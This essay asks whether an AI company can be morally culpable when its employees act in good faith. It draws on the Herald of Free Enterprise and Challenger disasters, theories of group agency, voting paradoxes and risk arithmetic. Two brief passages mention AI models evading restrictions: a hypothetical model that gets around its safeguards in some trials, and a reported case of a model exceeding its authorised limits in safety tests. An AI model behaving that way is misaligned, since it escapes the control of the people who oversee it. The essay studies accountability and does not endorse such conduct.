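# Can an AI company be culpable when its employees act in good faith?

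## The question and the terms it uses

Corporate culpability is blame that a company itself deserves, in addition to any blame its directors, managers and workers deserve as individuals. Lawyers face the issue when a company's business kills people and no individual seems guilty of killing them. Philosophers ask whether an organisation can do wrong at all. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) raise the question again, because their staff may be sincere and careful while their products put a great many people at risk. An older case, a shipwreck, shows the difficulty without the complications of AI.

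On the night of 6 March 1987, the car ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge for Dover with its bow doors open, flooded, and capsized within minutes. The British government's summary, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise* (2015), puts the death toll at 193. The inquiry's report, published in September 1987, lists 188 confirmed deaths, so both figures circulate.

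The Law Commission proposes law reform in England and Wales, and its report *Legislating the Criminal Code* (1996) describes what each person did. The assistant bosun, whose job was to shut the doors, was asleep in his cabin. The chief officer had a duty to make sure the doors were shut, but he took this to mean making sure that the assistant bosun was at the controls. Staying to watch the doors close would have taken him less than three minutes, but loading officers felt under so much pressure to leave the berth that they did not stay. The captain followed a system that the senior captain had approved, and the company's standing orders did not mention the bow doors. The company's ships had sailed with open doors before, and managers had not acted on the reports.

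Mr Justice Sheen, who held the inquiry, criticised the men on board but found that the underlying faults lay with the company's management. He wrote that "from top to bottom the body corporate was infected with the disease of sloppiness", and found that the directors had never asked themselves what orders the safety of their ships required.

In June 1989 prosecutors charged the company, by then called P & O European Ferries, and seven individuals with manslaughter. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Manslaughter Trial in ’87 British Ferry Disaster Collapses*, 27 days into the trial the judge, Sir Michael Turner, ruled that the case against the company and five of the individuals was too weak for a conviction. The prosecution then dropped the charges against the other two, the chief officer and the assistant bosun.

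The company escaped conviction because English law at the time treated a company as guilty of manslaughter only if a person senior enough to embody it was guilty too, and the individuals had escaped conviction. Turner refused to combine several people's lesser faults into one large fault of the company. To convict any individual, the prosecution had to prove that the person had either given no thought to an obvious and serious risk or recognised it and taken it anyway. Captains who worked for the company testified that the risk had never occurred to them. Witnesses from other shipping lines took different precautions, but they did not describe the Herald's system as obviously dangerous. "It was not obvious to any of these people until it happened to them," Turner said. Parliament created a separate offence of corporate manslaughter in 2007, so prosecutors today would not face quite the same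 obstacle.

An inquest jury had found unlawful killing in 187 cases and a judge had condemned the company's whole management, but the criminal court convicted nobody. In *Group Responsibility* (2019), the philosopher Christian List, who takes the example from Philip Pettit, calls this a responsibility gap, meaning that the blame due to individuals adds up to less than the harm seems to call for. Stephanie Collins, in *Collective Responsibility Gaps*, points out that this can happen because nobody did anything blameworthy, or because some people did but their blame is still out of proportion to the harm. Some of the ferry's crew were to blame. Sheen called the chief officer's failure the most immediate of the many faults behind the disaster, and the man who slept through the call to shut the doors also did something wrong, though nothing on the scale of 193 deaths.

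In a hypothetical AI company, a tester finds that a new model gets around its restrictions in a small share of trials, and she reports this honestly. Her manager finds that the figure is below the company's limit, which a committee set a year earlier for a weaker model. The directors see a summary showing that the model passed every check. They ask sensible questions, get truthful answers and approve the release, and the model goes on to do serious harm. Nobody lied or skipped a step. The people harmed would still want to say that the company did wrong, but it is hard to tell who or what that accusation is about.

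The comparison with the ferry is inexact because hardly anyone there had thought about the doors, whereas people at an AI company may talk about the danger every day. If they do, "sloppiness" is a poor word for what went wrong, and recklessness is a more likely charge.

### Cause, blame and liability

People who call a company responsible for a disaster may mean only that the company caused it. Causing harm does not by itself merit blame. In Collins's example, a storm can bring down a power line, but nobody blames it. Calling the company culpable adds that it deserves blame, which means that it did wrong and has neither an adequate justification nor an adequate excuse. A justification shows that the act was right after all, as when a firefighter breaks down a door. An excuse means the person is not to blame even though the act was wrong, as when a nurse gives the wrong drug from a bottle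 that somebody else mislabelled.

Collins also separates blame for the past from duties about the future. A company may have a duty to the public to clean up damage even if it was not to blame, and it may be to blame for damage it cannot repair.

Legal liability, which is separate from culpability, means that a court can order the company to stop, pay or undergo punishment. If Sheen was right, the ferry company was culpable, yet the criminal court could not hold it liable for manslaughter. It is also common for a company to be liable without being culpable. Under Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, as the Court of Appeal read it in a case the Law Commission discusses, an employer whose operations create a risk of injury to outsiders commits an offence unless it can show that preventing the risk was not reasonably practicable. The prosecutor does not have to prove what anybody knew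 or intended.

### Recklessness and good faith

Recklessness is consciously taking a substantial and unjustifiable risk of harm to others. A charge of recklessness fails if the accused was unaware of the risk, the risk was not substantial, or taking it was justified. The Law Commission proposed a similar definition for an offence of reckless killing, which a person would commit by unreasonably and consciously deciding to run a risk of causing death or serious injury.

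Awareness separates recklessness from negligence. A negligent person should have noticed the risk and did not. The test Turner applied in 1990 blurred this line because it also treated people as reckless if they gave no thought to an obvious danger. The Law Commission wanted to cover such people with a separate, less serious offence, killing by gross carelessness. If recklessness requires awareness, the ferry company's directors look negligent rather than reckless, though the reports of earlier sailings with open doors make this arguable. An AI company that publishes its own account of the dangers could hardly plead that nobody had thought of them. It is harder to say what it takes for the company itself, rather than a few of its employees, to be aware of something.

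The size of a risk depends on both how likely the harm is and how great it would be. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing ten thousand people comes to ten deaths on average (0.001 × 10,000), which most people would call substantial, although by far the most likely result is that nobody dies. A good safety record can therefore be misleading. The Herald's captain said through his lawyer that he had relied on procedures that had proved safe on 60,000 crossings. If one crossing in 60,000 ends in disaster, the risk on any given night is tiny, but a company that sails often enough will probably have a disaster.

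Recklessness also depends on whether the risk was justified. A surgeon who operates on a failing heart knowingly takes a large risk with the patient's life, but people don't call her reckless, because the patient stands to gain and has agreed. An AI company may also claim large benefits, or argue that a less careful rival would build the same system anyway. But most of the people who bear the risk have not agreed to it. The company's sincere belief that the risk is worth taking does not settle the matter either, because the test in the Law Commission's draft is whether the decision was unreasonable, and a sincere decision can be.

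A good-faith employee must therefore sincerely believe that the work is permissible and also take the care that their role can fairly demand. The assistant bosun presumably wished the passengers no harm, but he was asleep when his one safety task was due. The captain is a harder case because he followed the approved system, yet Sheen still held him responsible for the loss of the ship.

People dispute whether employees of AI companies meet this definition. A critic can say that someone who thinks the product might kill on a large scale, and who earns a good salary building it, ought to distrust the convenient belief that the work is permissible. A defender can answer that a junior engineer sees only a small part of the system, reports what she finds there, and may have decent reasons to think that her leaving would make things worse. A role can also fairly demand more as rank rises, so a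 chief executive owes much more than the honest report expected of a tester. In a large company, probably some employees meet the standard and others don't. Assuming that they all do is still useful, because it rules out individual fault and leaves only the question of the company's own culpability.

### Fault that belongs to the group

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg sorted the ways in which a group can bear responsibility in an essay called "Collective Responsibility". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* sets out his four arrangements, in which "liable" means open to blame and has nothing to do with lawsuits:

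- The whole group is liable although only some members are at fault. When several sailors misbehave in port, the US Navy may deny shore leave to every enlisted sailor on the ship.
- The group is liable through a fault that every member shares, whether or not each member's fault contributed to the harm. Many people drive home drunk, and only the unlucky ones hit somebody.
- The group is liable because every member's fault contributed to the harm, as when several people together push a boulder off a cliff onto a car.
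- The group is liable through a fault of its own, which is collective and does not distribute to its members.

Only the last of these can apply to a company in which everyone acts in good faith. In the crew example a few sailors are guilty, and in the drunk-driver and boulder examples everyone involved is at fault. If nobody at the company has done wrong, there is no personal fault to attribute to the company or spread among its members, so any fault must belong to the company itself. This arrangement has also caused by far the most argument, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

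Not every collection of people can be at fault in this way. List imagines a stampede in a town centre, in which an unforeseeable flow of pedestrians leaves people injured although the pedestrians, the police and the council did nothing wrong. The crowd is too loosely organised to be blamed. A company, however, is a group agent, an organisation that forms judgments and aims through its own procedures and acts on them. Its decisions can differ from what any one member would have decided alone.

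That difference may not be enough. An individualist, who thinks that only persons can be culpable, can reply that if nobody on the ferry or in its offices had done wrong, the sinking would have been a terrible accident, like the stampede, and nobody's fault. List, who rejects individualism, grants that responsibility gaps do not refute it. Disliking the thought of a great harm with too little blame to match is not evidence that a company can bear the remaining blame. Anyone who wants to blame the company must first show that it is fit to be blamed.

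The first question is whether a company can be culpable when none of its members is. The second is what anyone may then do to it, such as regulating it, punishing it or making it pay. An answer to one does not settle the other. A company's guilt would not justify every penalty, since fines and closures also hurt innocent people, and courts can often stop a company or make it pay without asking whether it deserves blame.

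There are four main views on culpability. One is that a company with its own procedures for judging and deciding can be a moral agent, able to grasp moral reasons and act on them, and so can deserve blame even when no employee does. Individualists hold that blame aimed at a company is either blame for certain people inside it or a mistake. Sceptics about good faith hold that a close examination of a corporate disaster usually reveals someone, often someone senior, who should have acted otherwise. Others defend the practice of blaming companies because of what it expresses or achieves, without claiming that companies are moral agents. The sceptics' view is compatible with any of the other three because it concerns how often everyone in a harmful company is blameless, not what such a company would deserve.

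## The case that a company can itself be culpable

Companies act only through people. When an AI company releases a new model to the public, one person types the command on another's instructions. A case for blaming the company has to start by explaining how such acts become the company's own.

### How an employee's act becomes the company's

The best-known explanation comes from the philosopher Peter French, who published it in a 1979 article and gave it two chapters of his 1984 book, *Collective and Corporate Responsibility*. French argued that every company has an internal decision structure with two parts. The first is a chart of roles that sets out who reports to whom and who may approve what. The second is a set of rules for recognising a decision as the company's, for instance that the right committee took it by the right vote and that it fits established policy.

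Suppose that a tired vice-president at an AI company signs an order for 100,000 chips so that she can go home. Her signature can also be described as the company buying chips to carry out its plan to train larger models, because her role authorizes her to sign and the order fits that plan. She may think the plan is silly. Many people contributed to the purchase for their own reasons, but the company's roles and plans make their contributions a single act done for the company's reasons. If she had ordered the chips to resell for herself, she would have been stealing, and the theft would not have been company policy.

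This matters to French because he ties this kind of accountability to intention. If a company can act on purpose, and its purposes are not just those of particular employees, then others can hold the company accountable as well as those employees.

Critics objected that official charts are a poor guide to how companies make decisions. Two executives may settle a matter over lunch and have the committee record it afterwards. If the decision structure includes only the official rules, a company could disown any wrong by having a policy against it. But including every informal habit makes it hard to distinguish the company's reasons from those of its influential members. The objection is weakest where honest staff follow the official procedure and still cause harm. A bigger limitation is that an agent can act for reasons without understanding moral reasons. A fox has reasons for killing hens,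 for example, but people don't blame it.

### Agency and fitness for blame

List and Pettit, who wrote *Group Agency* (2011) together, start with the requirements for any agent, human or not. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List 2021) defines an agent as something that has beliefs and goals and can act on its surroundings to pursue those goals in light of its beliefs. It must also be minimally rational, meaning that its beliefs are mostly consistent and responsive to evidence, and its actions mostly serve its goals. Pettit's example is a small robot that stands fallen cylinders upright on a table. It sometimes knocks one off the edge, but it succeeds often enough that an observer can recognize this as a failure.

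An AI company seems to qualify easily as an agent. It forecasts what its rivals will launch, wants to launch first, and changes its plans when a forecast turns out wrong. List argues that if nobody can explain how companies and states behave without treating them as agents, there is a provisional reason to think they really are agents, just as physicists' need for gravity in their explanations is a reason to believe in gravity. He gives the examples of economists, who explain what firms do by treating each firm as an agent in pursuit of profit, and scholars of international relations, who explained the Cold War by treating the United States and the Soviet Union as players in a game. His argument is a reply to the objection that "the company believes" is only short for "the managers believe".

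A critic can accept the principle and still doubt that we need to talk about a company's beliefs, even if doing so is convenient. The argument also proves little about morality, since an agent can be purely self-interested. List remarks that a profit-maximising firm may fit the economist's picture of such an agent better than any human does.

Agency by itself comes cheap. On a generous reading, as List accepts, a thermostat has it. Blame needs more, and Pettit proposed three conditions, modelled on the old catechism's account of serious sin (grave matter, full knowledge and full consent):

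- The agent faces a morally significant choice, in which it could do something good or bad, right or wrong.
- The agent can understand the moral reasons for and against each option, and has access to the evidence it needs to judge them.
- The agent has enough control to choose on the basis of that judgment.

Any company of some size faces morally significant choices sooner or later. Understanding looks harder, because a company has no head to understand things with. Pettit's answer is that a group forms a judgment when somebody puts a proposition to it and its procedure endorses the proposition, whether by a general vote, through a subcommittee or by the ruling of one official. The members can judge in their own lives that a product is dangerous or a deal unfair. They can therefore put such propositions on the company's agenda, and the company can come to judge them too. (Individualists reply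 that an agent which feels nothing cannot really grasp a wrong.)

An employee carries out whatever a company does, so the employee, rather than the company, seems to be in control. Pettit compares the company to water boiling in a sealed flask until the glass breaks. One particular molecule cracks the glass, but because the water was boiling, it was nearly certain that some molecule would. In the same way, a company that assigns a task, appoints a supervisor and has a replacement ready makes sure that somebody will do the task. The company therefore controls whether the task gets done, even though the employee controls whether she is the one who does it. If an engineer refuses to release a model, someone else will probably release it a couple of days later. If she does release it, she is still responsible for her own part.

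List thinks a company can be culpable without having human rights, though the fear that one implies the other sometimes leads people to deny that companies can be culpable. In his view, a company may need rights to own property and hire staff, but only because people benefit when it has them. It has no experiences, so it doesn't matter for its own sake, but he sees no contradiction in holding it responsible.

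### A committee that releases what every member would hold back

The British philosopher Anthony Quinton held that saying a group believes something is an indirect way of saying that all or most of its members believe it. List and Pettit reply mainly with a puzzle about voting called the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars first noticed it in courts with several judges, and it is easy to reproduce in an AI company.

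Suppose a company releases a model if and only if three safety conditions hold: the model's dangerous abilities are below a set limit, its safeguards stop people misusing it, and the company could detect and halt it if it misbehaved. A three-person committee decides by majority vote whether each condition holds, and the release decision follows automatically from the results.

| | Abilities below the limit? | Safeguards work? | Company could halt it? | Release? |
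|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Chloe | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Committee | Yes (2 to 1) | Yes (2 to 1) | Yes (2 to 1) | Yes |

Each of the three members doubts a different condition, so each would hold the model back. But every condition passes by 2 votes to 1, so under the procedure, the company releases the model.

A month later the committee considers another model. This time all three members doubt the safeguards and have no other worry. Each member would again hold the model back, and this time the committee does too, because it votes 3 to 0 that the safeguards are inadequate. All three members opposed release both times, but the committee decided to release the first model and hold back the second. So nobody could work out the committee's judgment on release from the members' judgments on release. The committee's judgment depends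 instead on what its members think about other questions.

If the committee also voted directly on release, it would be on record as holding that all three conditions were met and that the model must not be released, which contradicts its own rule. If it voted only on release, it would be consistent but could not give a reason for its decision, because a majority rejects each member's reason.

List and Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem is general. Suppose a group has to judge several logically connected questions, and its procedure gives every member equal weight, works for any consistent opinions the members hold, and always produces a complete and consistent set of answers. Such a procedure can't settle every question by applying a rule to the members' opinions on that question alone. Franz Dietrich and List later proved a related result that replaces equal weight with the weaker requirement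 that no single member dictates the answers. Changing the voting rule, say from a simple majority to two thirds, therefore doesn't solve the problem.

Pettit infers that a group which keeps its judgments consistent has a point of view of its own and is an agent distinct from its members. He assumes this last step, which is open to doubt. A university that averages three examiners' marks may award a grade that none of them would have given, but we would not conclude that the average has a point of view. The dilemma does refute Quinton's account of group beliefs, but to show that a company can be culpable, one must also show that it can meet Pettit's conditions about understanding and control.

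The full reversal, in which every member opposes the result, must be rare. If each member independently finds each condition met two times in three, it happens in about 2 per cent of votes. A milder version is common. On the same assumptions, about 41 per cent of votes end in a release, and in nearly half of those at least two of the three members would have held the model back. Real colleagues look at the same evidence and talk to one another, so they would agree more often, and both kinds of reversal would probably be rarer than these figures suggest.

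The obvious objection is that Ana and the other two would discover, just by talking, that they all opposed the release, and would stop it. If they knew this and still let the procedure run, they could hardly claim good faith, and Pettit himself counts people who could have blocked a group's action among those responsible for it.

The members in this example are therefore blameless only if they can't see where the votes are leading. In Pettit's own version, the workers of a company they own together decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. The chair takes a show of hands on whether the danger is serious, whether the guard would work and whether the loss of pay is bearable. He then announces that the workers will give up the rise, without ever asking whether any of them wants to. Pettit stipulates that none of them was in a position to foresee what the procedure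 would do.

That is hard to believe of a committee of three. It is more plausible in a large company, where separate teams may judge the conditions weeks apart and the person who signs the release sees only three ticks. Nobody asks Ana what she thinks of the release, because the release isn't her job. But then the voting paradox explains little of the problem, which comes from how the company divides up its tasks. The ignorance also can't last. Once one such release has come to light, whoever runs the procedure has a reason to add a final question, and leaving it out becomes that person's fault.

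The members might notice this and still go along in good faith, because each has a reason to defer to the other two. Ana knows that two careful colleagues think the model's abilities are below the limit, so perhaps she should trust them over herself, and Ben and Chloe should do the same about their own doubts. But suppose each member judges a condition correctly 70 per cent of the time, and that before the vote each condition was as likely to hold as not. One yes and one no cancel out, so a 2 to 1 vote in favour of a condition leaves it 70 per cent likely to hold. If the conditions are independent, the chance that all three hold is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 per cent. It was reasonable to pass each condition as more likely than not, but the release was still a bad bet.

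The rule recorded three narrow majorities as three plain yeses, discarding the vote margins that would have warned the company. This looks like a defect in how the company reasons, so it supports Pettit's view better than the paradox alone does. Even so, somebody at the company could have done the calculation using the actual vote counts.

### Why blame the company as well

Pettit thinks that if a company is fit for blame, there is a point in blaming it as well as the people involved, because those people may all have excuses. They may be ignorant of the harm through no fault of their own. They may reasonably believe that their own part makes no difference, like a member of a firing squad who knows that the others will shoot anyway. They may fear that stopping alone would make things worse, like a driver in a line of speeding cars who is afraid to brake. Or they may be under pressure that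 most people would give in to.

A company may be culpable even when excuses like these clear all its members, because the same excuses need not be available to the company. In a loose crowd, they would leave nobody to blame. An engineer can truthfully say that a colleague would finish her work if she left, but the company can't say this about itself, because its model won't get built if it stops. The company can offer a version of the same excuse, that a rival would build a similar model. Whether that excuses the company depends on whether the claim is true and whether it is a good enough excuse.

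List's warning that a responsibility gap doesn't prove companies culpable also applies here, but Pettit doesn't use the gap as proof. He first argues from his three conditions that companies are fit for blame, then uses the gap to show what people would lose by declining to blame them.

Pettit also argues that if only individuals can deserve blame, people have an incentive to organise themselves so that no individual ever does. The founders of a company could divide the safety checks among teams so that nobody saw the whole danger, take the profits, and point out after a disaster that every team had done its job. Pettit would hold the company responsible for organising itself so that harm was likely.

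The founders in this story aren't acting in good faith, though, so an individualist can blame them. Pettit replies that a company is responsible for what it does even if its founders shaped it badly, much as a grown child is responsible even if the parents raised them badly. His argument is stronger when a company drifts into such an arrangement because it is comfortable, without anyone planning it. Even then, it shows only that blaming companies is useful, not that they deserve it, and a law that made companies pay for harm regardless of fault might remove the same incentive.

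### What an AI company's rules show about it

Large AI companies are promising candidates for this kind of blame because they publish rules for judging how dangerous their models are and deciding how to respond. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its rules the Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and relies on documents called Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports (*Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026).

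OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework, which sorts dangerous abilities into levels such as High and Critical. Under the April 2025 version, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evidence and made recommendations, the company's leadership decided, and a safety committee of the board oversaw the process. The board could reverse a decision. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that changes were coming, so these details may change.

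Structures like these meet Pettit's conditions fairly well. Whether to release a model that could help people break into computer systems is a morally significant choice. OpenAI made a judgment about danger in the company's name when it classed GPT-6 Astra, in *Path to Astra* (2026), as its first model at the Critical level for cyberattack. There is also evidence of control. In *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), Reuters passed on a report that the company had dropped the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do.

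It is less clear that these judgments belong to the company rather than to a few people at the top. The theorems about voting assume that no one person dictates the outcome. If a chief executive alone decides on releases, the company's judgment is just the executive's, and the discursive dilemma gives no reason to look for a second culprit. French's account fits this case better because it doesn't depend on voting. A lone executive still applies limits that others set, relies on reports that others wrote and approves releases for the company's reasons. But the more a company's decisions follow one person's wishes, the weaker the case for a separate corporate culprit, whatever framework the company has published.

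Anthropic's 2026 revision is a useful test of the condition about control. The company had earlier pledged to pause development if it found its safeguards inadequate, which tied a judgment directly to an action. Version 3.0 dropped the pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This change might seem to make Anthropic less able to act on its moral judgments, and so less fit for blame.

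That would confuse having an ability with using it. De Haan (2022) insists on this distinction in *Collective moral agency and self-induced moral incapacity*, using the example of a law firm that never settles a case because its reputation depends on fighting. Its lawyers know how to settle, so the firm can settle and chooses not to. Likewise, Anthropic can still stop. Revising the policy was a company decision on a moral question, and people who think it was wrong can criticise the company for it.

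Competition might excuse a company's conduct, but that is a separate question from whether the company can be culpable at all. De Haan discusses clothing manufacturers that must keep labour costs very low to survive, and allows that outside pressure may excuse some of what they do. An excuse covers only a particular act, so the manufacturer is still subject to moral demands, unlike a small child, who is too young to be subject to them at all. A company that pleads competition also concedes that it is a moral agent, since only a moral agent needs an excuse.

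A company might also have an admirable framework on paper and ignore it. The philosopher Frank Hindriks holds that a company is a moral agent only if it has moral policies that its members accept and apply. De Haan argues persuasively that this asks too much. On Hindriks's view, a company that disregarded its own safety rules would stop being a moral agent, and so would escape blame for conduct that seems to deserve it. De Haan requires only that members be able to raise moral reasons, bring the evidence to the people who decide, and have the decision depend on those reasons. Hindriks has a point about reliability, though, because if staff rarely raise moral concerns, and to no effect, it is hard to say the company understands them.

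### When bad design removes the capacity

Some companies may fail even de Haan's modest test. He describes three ways an organisation can lose the ability to respond to moral reasons. It can restrict its agenda so that no member can put a moral concern up for decision. It can cut the path between the people who see the evidence and the people who decide, often gradually and unintentionally, through reorganisation. Or it can hand moral questions to a unit with no power over what the organisation does. His example is an intelligence agency that sets up an office to think about privacy and makes sure it can't influence data collection.

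The hypothetical AI company whose tester's finding never reached the directors has partly cut the path by which such findings reach them. De Haan treats this as a matter of degree, and one lost finding wouldn't make a company unable to understand moral reasons. A company whose summaries routinely left out such findings would come closer to that. An advisory safety team whose recommendations the leadership could ignore without reading would resemble the privacy office.

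According to de Haan, a bad culture doesn't have the same effect. He imagines an investment firm full of greedy people, where anyone who raises a moral objection loses her job. That threat gives her a strong reason to keep quiet, but she can still speak, and her colleagues can listen and refrain from punishing her. The firm therefore keeps its moral capacity and is to blame for not using it. The difference between a formal ban and certain dismissal seems small, and an employee might barely notice it. De Haan distinguishes them because the obstacle in the greedy firm is how people behave, which they could change without altering any rule.

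De Haan argues that a company that disables its own moral capacity can still be blamed later for what it does in that state. Otherwise, a company could escape blame by organising itself badly enough. De Haan gives the example of a man who hypnotises himself so that he will rob a bank, and who shoots a teller during the robbery. While he is under hypnosis, it is useless to reason with him, and the police can only try to contain him. Once he comes round, people rightly blame him for the robbery and the killing, because he put himself in that state. Similarly, the company had a duty to keep its procedures in working order, and once somebody has repaired them, it must answer for what it did in the meantime.

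The same holds if nobody meant the damage, as when a merger happens to cut off the safety staff. De Haan calls this negligence. In his view, the lack of intention may reduce how much blame the company deserves, but not which things it deserves blame for. He also thinks companies are easier to restore than people, because members or outsiders can always rewrite a company's rules, while a person's brain injury may be permanent.

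"Always" goes too far, since a company may go bankrupt or dissolve before anyone repairs it. Blaming a company only after it has been repaired is also somewhat awkward, because it gives the company a reason to delay the repair. And if the founders built the organisation without moral capacity, it never had a duty it could neglect. De Haan then holds whoever designed it responsible, which doesn't help if the designers acted in good faith.

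List would rather prevent the situation by requiring a powerful organisation in a high-stakes business to show, before it gets a licence, that it has procedures that make it fit to bear responsibility. If the ferry company fell short of that standard, he argues, nobody should have permitted it to run ferries. By the same reasoning, an AI company that defended itself by saying it was too badly organised to understand moral reasons would give the authorities grounds to shut it down.

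## How a company can be at fault when no employee is

A company may be capable of being blamed but have done nothing to deserve it. If all its employees acted in good faith, any wrong must come from how their work fits together. This can happen in at least four ways. Teams may hold separate warnings that nobody compares. Risks that are individually too small to worry anyone may add up. Staff may follow habits inherited from people who have since left. Or each employee may have a good reason to take part in work that they should collectively stop.

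Any of these can also be bad luck. Pettit's conditions for blame include access to the evidence and control over the choice, and the crowd in the stampede had neither. For a company, it helps to ask in each case whether it could have found out about the danger and then acted differently.

### Warnings that nobody compares

Suppose an AI company halts a release if the chance of disaster is 10 per cent or more. One in a hundred models of this kind is dangerous, so the chance before testing is 1 per cent. Three teams then test the model in different ways, and each finds one warning sign. Each sign turns up five times as often in dangerous models as in safe ones (a likelihood ratio of 5).

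A chance of 1 per cent means odds of 1 to 99. One warning multiplies the odds by 5, which makes them 5 to 99, or about 5 per cent. Three warnings multiply them by 5 × 5 × 5, which makes them 125 to 99, or about 56 per cent. The table shows the same calculation for 10,000 models, assuming each warning appears in half of the dangerous models and a tenth of the safe ones.

| Warnings that someone has put together | Dangerous models with these warnings | Safe models with these warnings | Chance that such a model is dangerous |
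|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| One | 50 | 990 | 5% |
| Two | 25 | 99 | 20% |
| Three | 12.5 | 9.9 | 56% |

Each team sees a 5 per cent chance that the model is dangerous, which is below the limit, and rightly carries on. But the company's files contain evidence that the model is more likely to be dangerous than safe. Any two teams that compared notes would have put the chance at 20 per cent, so a single conversation could have stopped the release.

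The calculation assumes that the signs are independent within each group, so a dangerous model with one sign is no more likely than other dangerous models to have another, and the same is true of safe models. If all three teams had noticed the same odd behaviour in the same logs, their reports would count as only one warning, and the chance would still be 5 per cent. The company therefore can't just count warnings, and somebody has to understand how the tests relate to one another.

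The company's mistake was to apply a limit meant for all the evidence to each piece separately. Its teams report a result only if it crosses 10 per cent, so the directors hear nothing. The testers are blameless because the rule looks sensible and they don't know what the other teams have found. Even the person who wrote the rule may be blameless, if one team did all the testing at the time and the company later split it up.

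A company could avoid the mistake by having every team report every warning. With the figures above, more than a quarter of all models would then produce at least one report, and nearly all of those models would be safe. It would be unreasonable to halt them all, but reading the reports is a small burden compared with a disaster. A company that divides its safety testing among several teams also has good reason to expect them to see different parts of a danger.

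The company can be at fault here because it had reasonable access to the combined evidence and could have halted the release. Its fault looks more like negligence than recklessness, because nobody presented the 56 per cent figure to the company, and on Pettit's account a group judges only what somebody presents to it. But if nobody could have recognised the signs as warnings until after the disaster, the release was only a bad outcome.

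### Small risks that add up

Suppose that over a year the company's managers make 200 decisions about a model already on sale. One manager lets it use a new tool, and another relaxes a filter that annoys customers. Each decision carries a 0.05 per cent chance of disaster. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one leads to disaster is 1 − 0.9995²⁰⁰, or about 9.5 per cent. After 2,000 such decisions, it is about 63 per cent.

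Adding up the risks doesn't show that the company did something wrong that none of its managers did. If weighing harm against benefit justifies each risk, it justifies the total as well. Suppose a disaster would do 1,000 units of harm, and each decision brings 1 unit of benefit and a 0.0005 chance of disaster. The expected harm of one decision is half a unit, so the decision is worth taking. All 200 decisions together bring 200 units of benefit for roughly 100 units of expected harm, which is about the same ratio.

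The company is at fault only if splitting up the decisions hides something. For instance, the managers may treat a 0.05 per cent risk as zero. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit listed ignoring small chances as a common mistake in moral arithmetic. He pointed out that a tiny chance matters when people will take it many times. A manager who ignores the risk will approve a change that brings only a tenth of a unit of benefit. Two hundred such changes bring 20 units of benefit for the same 100 units of expected harm.

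The benefits may also overlap, so that the fortieth new tool is probably worth less than the first, but a manager who considers only that tool may not notice. Or the public may be owed a limit on the total risk, whatever the benefits, because the people who bear it never agreed to it. If that limit were 5 per cent a year, the company would have exceeded it although no manager had broken any rule. No manager alone could have kept the company within the limit, since none knew what the others were approving.

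If 200 unconnected firms each took one of these risks, the public would face the same 9.5 per cent, but the firms as a group would be no more blameworthy than the crowd in the stampede. A single company, however, can decide how much risk to take in total. Collins uses the oil company BP to contrast a spill that one employee causes by acting outside his role with a spill that the company's oversight procedures more or less guaranteed would happen eventually. In the second case, the company itself is the cause. A company that never adds up its small risks creates the same kind of near-certainty, but more slowly.

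Small risks are hard to add up because no test can distinguish a risk of 0.05 per cent from one of 0.005 per cent. Confusing the two does not affect any single decision, but it greatly changes the total, since 200 independent risks come to about 9.5 per cent at the larger size and only 1 per cent at the smaller. A company that tried to estimate the total and got it wrong has a decent excuse. One that never tried is culpable if the total was more than it could justify, but the 9.5 per cent alone shows only that a bad outcome was likelier than anyone thought.

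### Habits that outlast the people who formed them

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight on 28 January 1986, and all seven people on board died. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets. Rubber rings were supposed to seal the joint, but they had stiffened in the cold. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had argued against launching at such a low temperature. Managers at NASA, the US space agency, disputed their evidence, and Thiokol's managers then overruled the engineers and approved the launch.

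In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the American sociologist Diane Vaughan found that the managers had mostly followed NASA's rules, and that these rules and the agency's habits had led them to accept the danger. Many people had concluded that the managers knowingly risked the astronauts' lives to keep to a schedule. Vaughan suspected something similar at first, but rejected it.

On Vaughan's account, the problem began in 1981, when engineers found that gas had damaged a ring on the shuttle's second flight. The design allowed for no damage. The engineers investigated, decided that the damage was limited and that a second ring would serve as a back-up, and recorded the risk as acceptable. When they found damage again, they compared it with what they had already accepted, and when it was worse, they had a reason to extend the limit a little further. Vaughan called this the normalisation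 of deviance. Pressure to launch on time also went back years, to bargains that politicians and senior officials had made over the shuttle's budget, and by 1986 it felt like an ordinary part of the job.

These habits shaped the argument on the last evening. NASA expected engineers to support a warning with numbers, and Thiokol's looked weak because rings had been damaged on a much warmer flight as well as on the coldest one. The presidential commission that investigated the accident later made a better comparison by including the flights without damage. All four flights with rings at 63°F (17°C) or below had shown damage, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F (19°C) or above. The figures had been available all along, so this was partly another case of warnings that nobody put together.

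An engineer who joined the shuttle programme in 1985 would have found a signed record that damaged O-rings were an acceptable risk, along with test results and a long run of safe flights. Nobody can do a job while doubting everything that earlier staff have approved. But the safe flights were poor evidence. The shuttle had flown 24 times before Challenger's last flight, and even if every flight had carried a 4 per cent chance of disaster, there would have been a 38 per cent chance (0.96²⁴) that all 24 would go well.

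The Challenger case is an imperfect example of blameless staff. Many of the people who had accepted the earlier damage were still working on the boosters in 1986, and a manager who overrules his own specialists the night before a launch is not being especially careful. The commission concluded that Thiokol's management had changed its mind to accommodate a major customer. A government agency and its contractor also shared the fault, so it's hard to say which of them had the bad habit.

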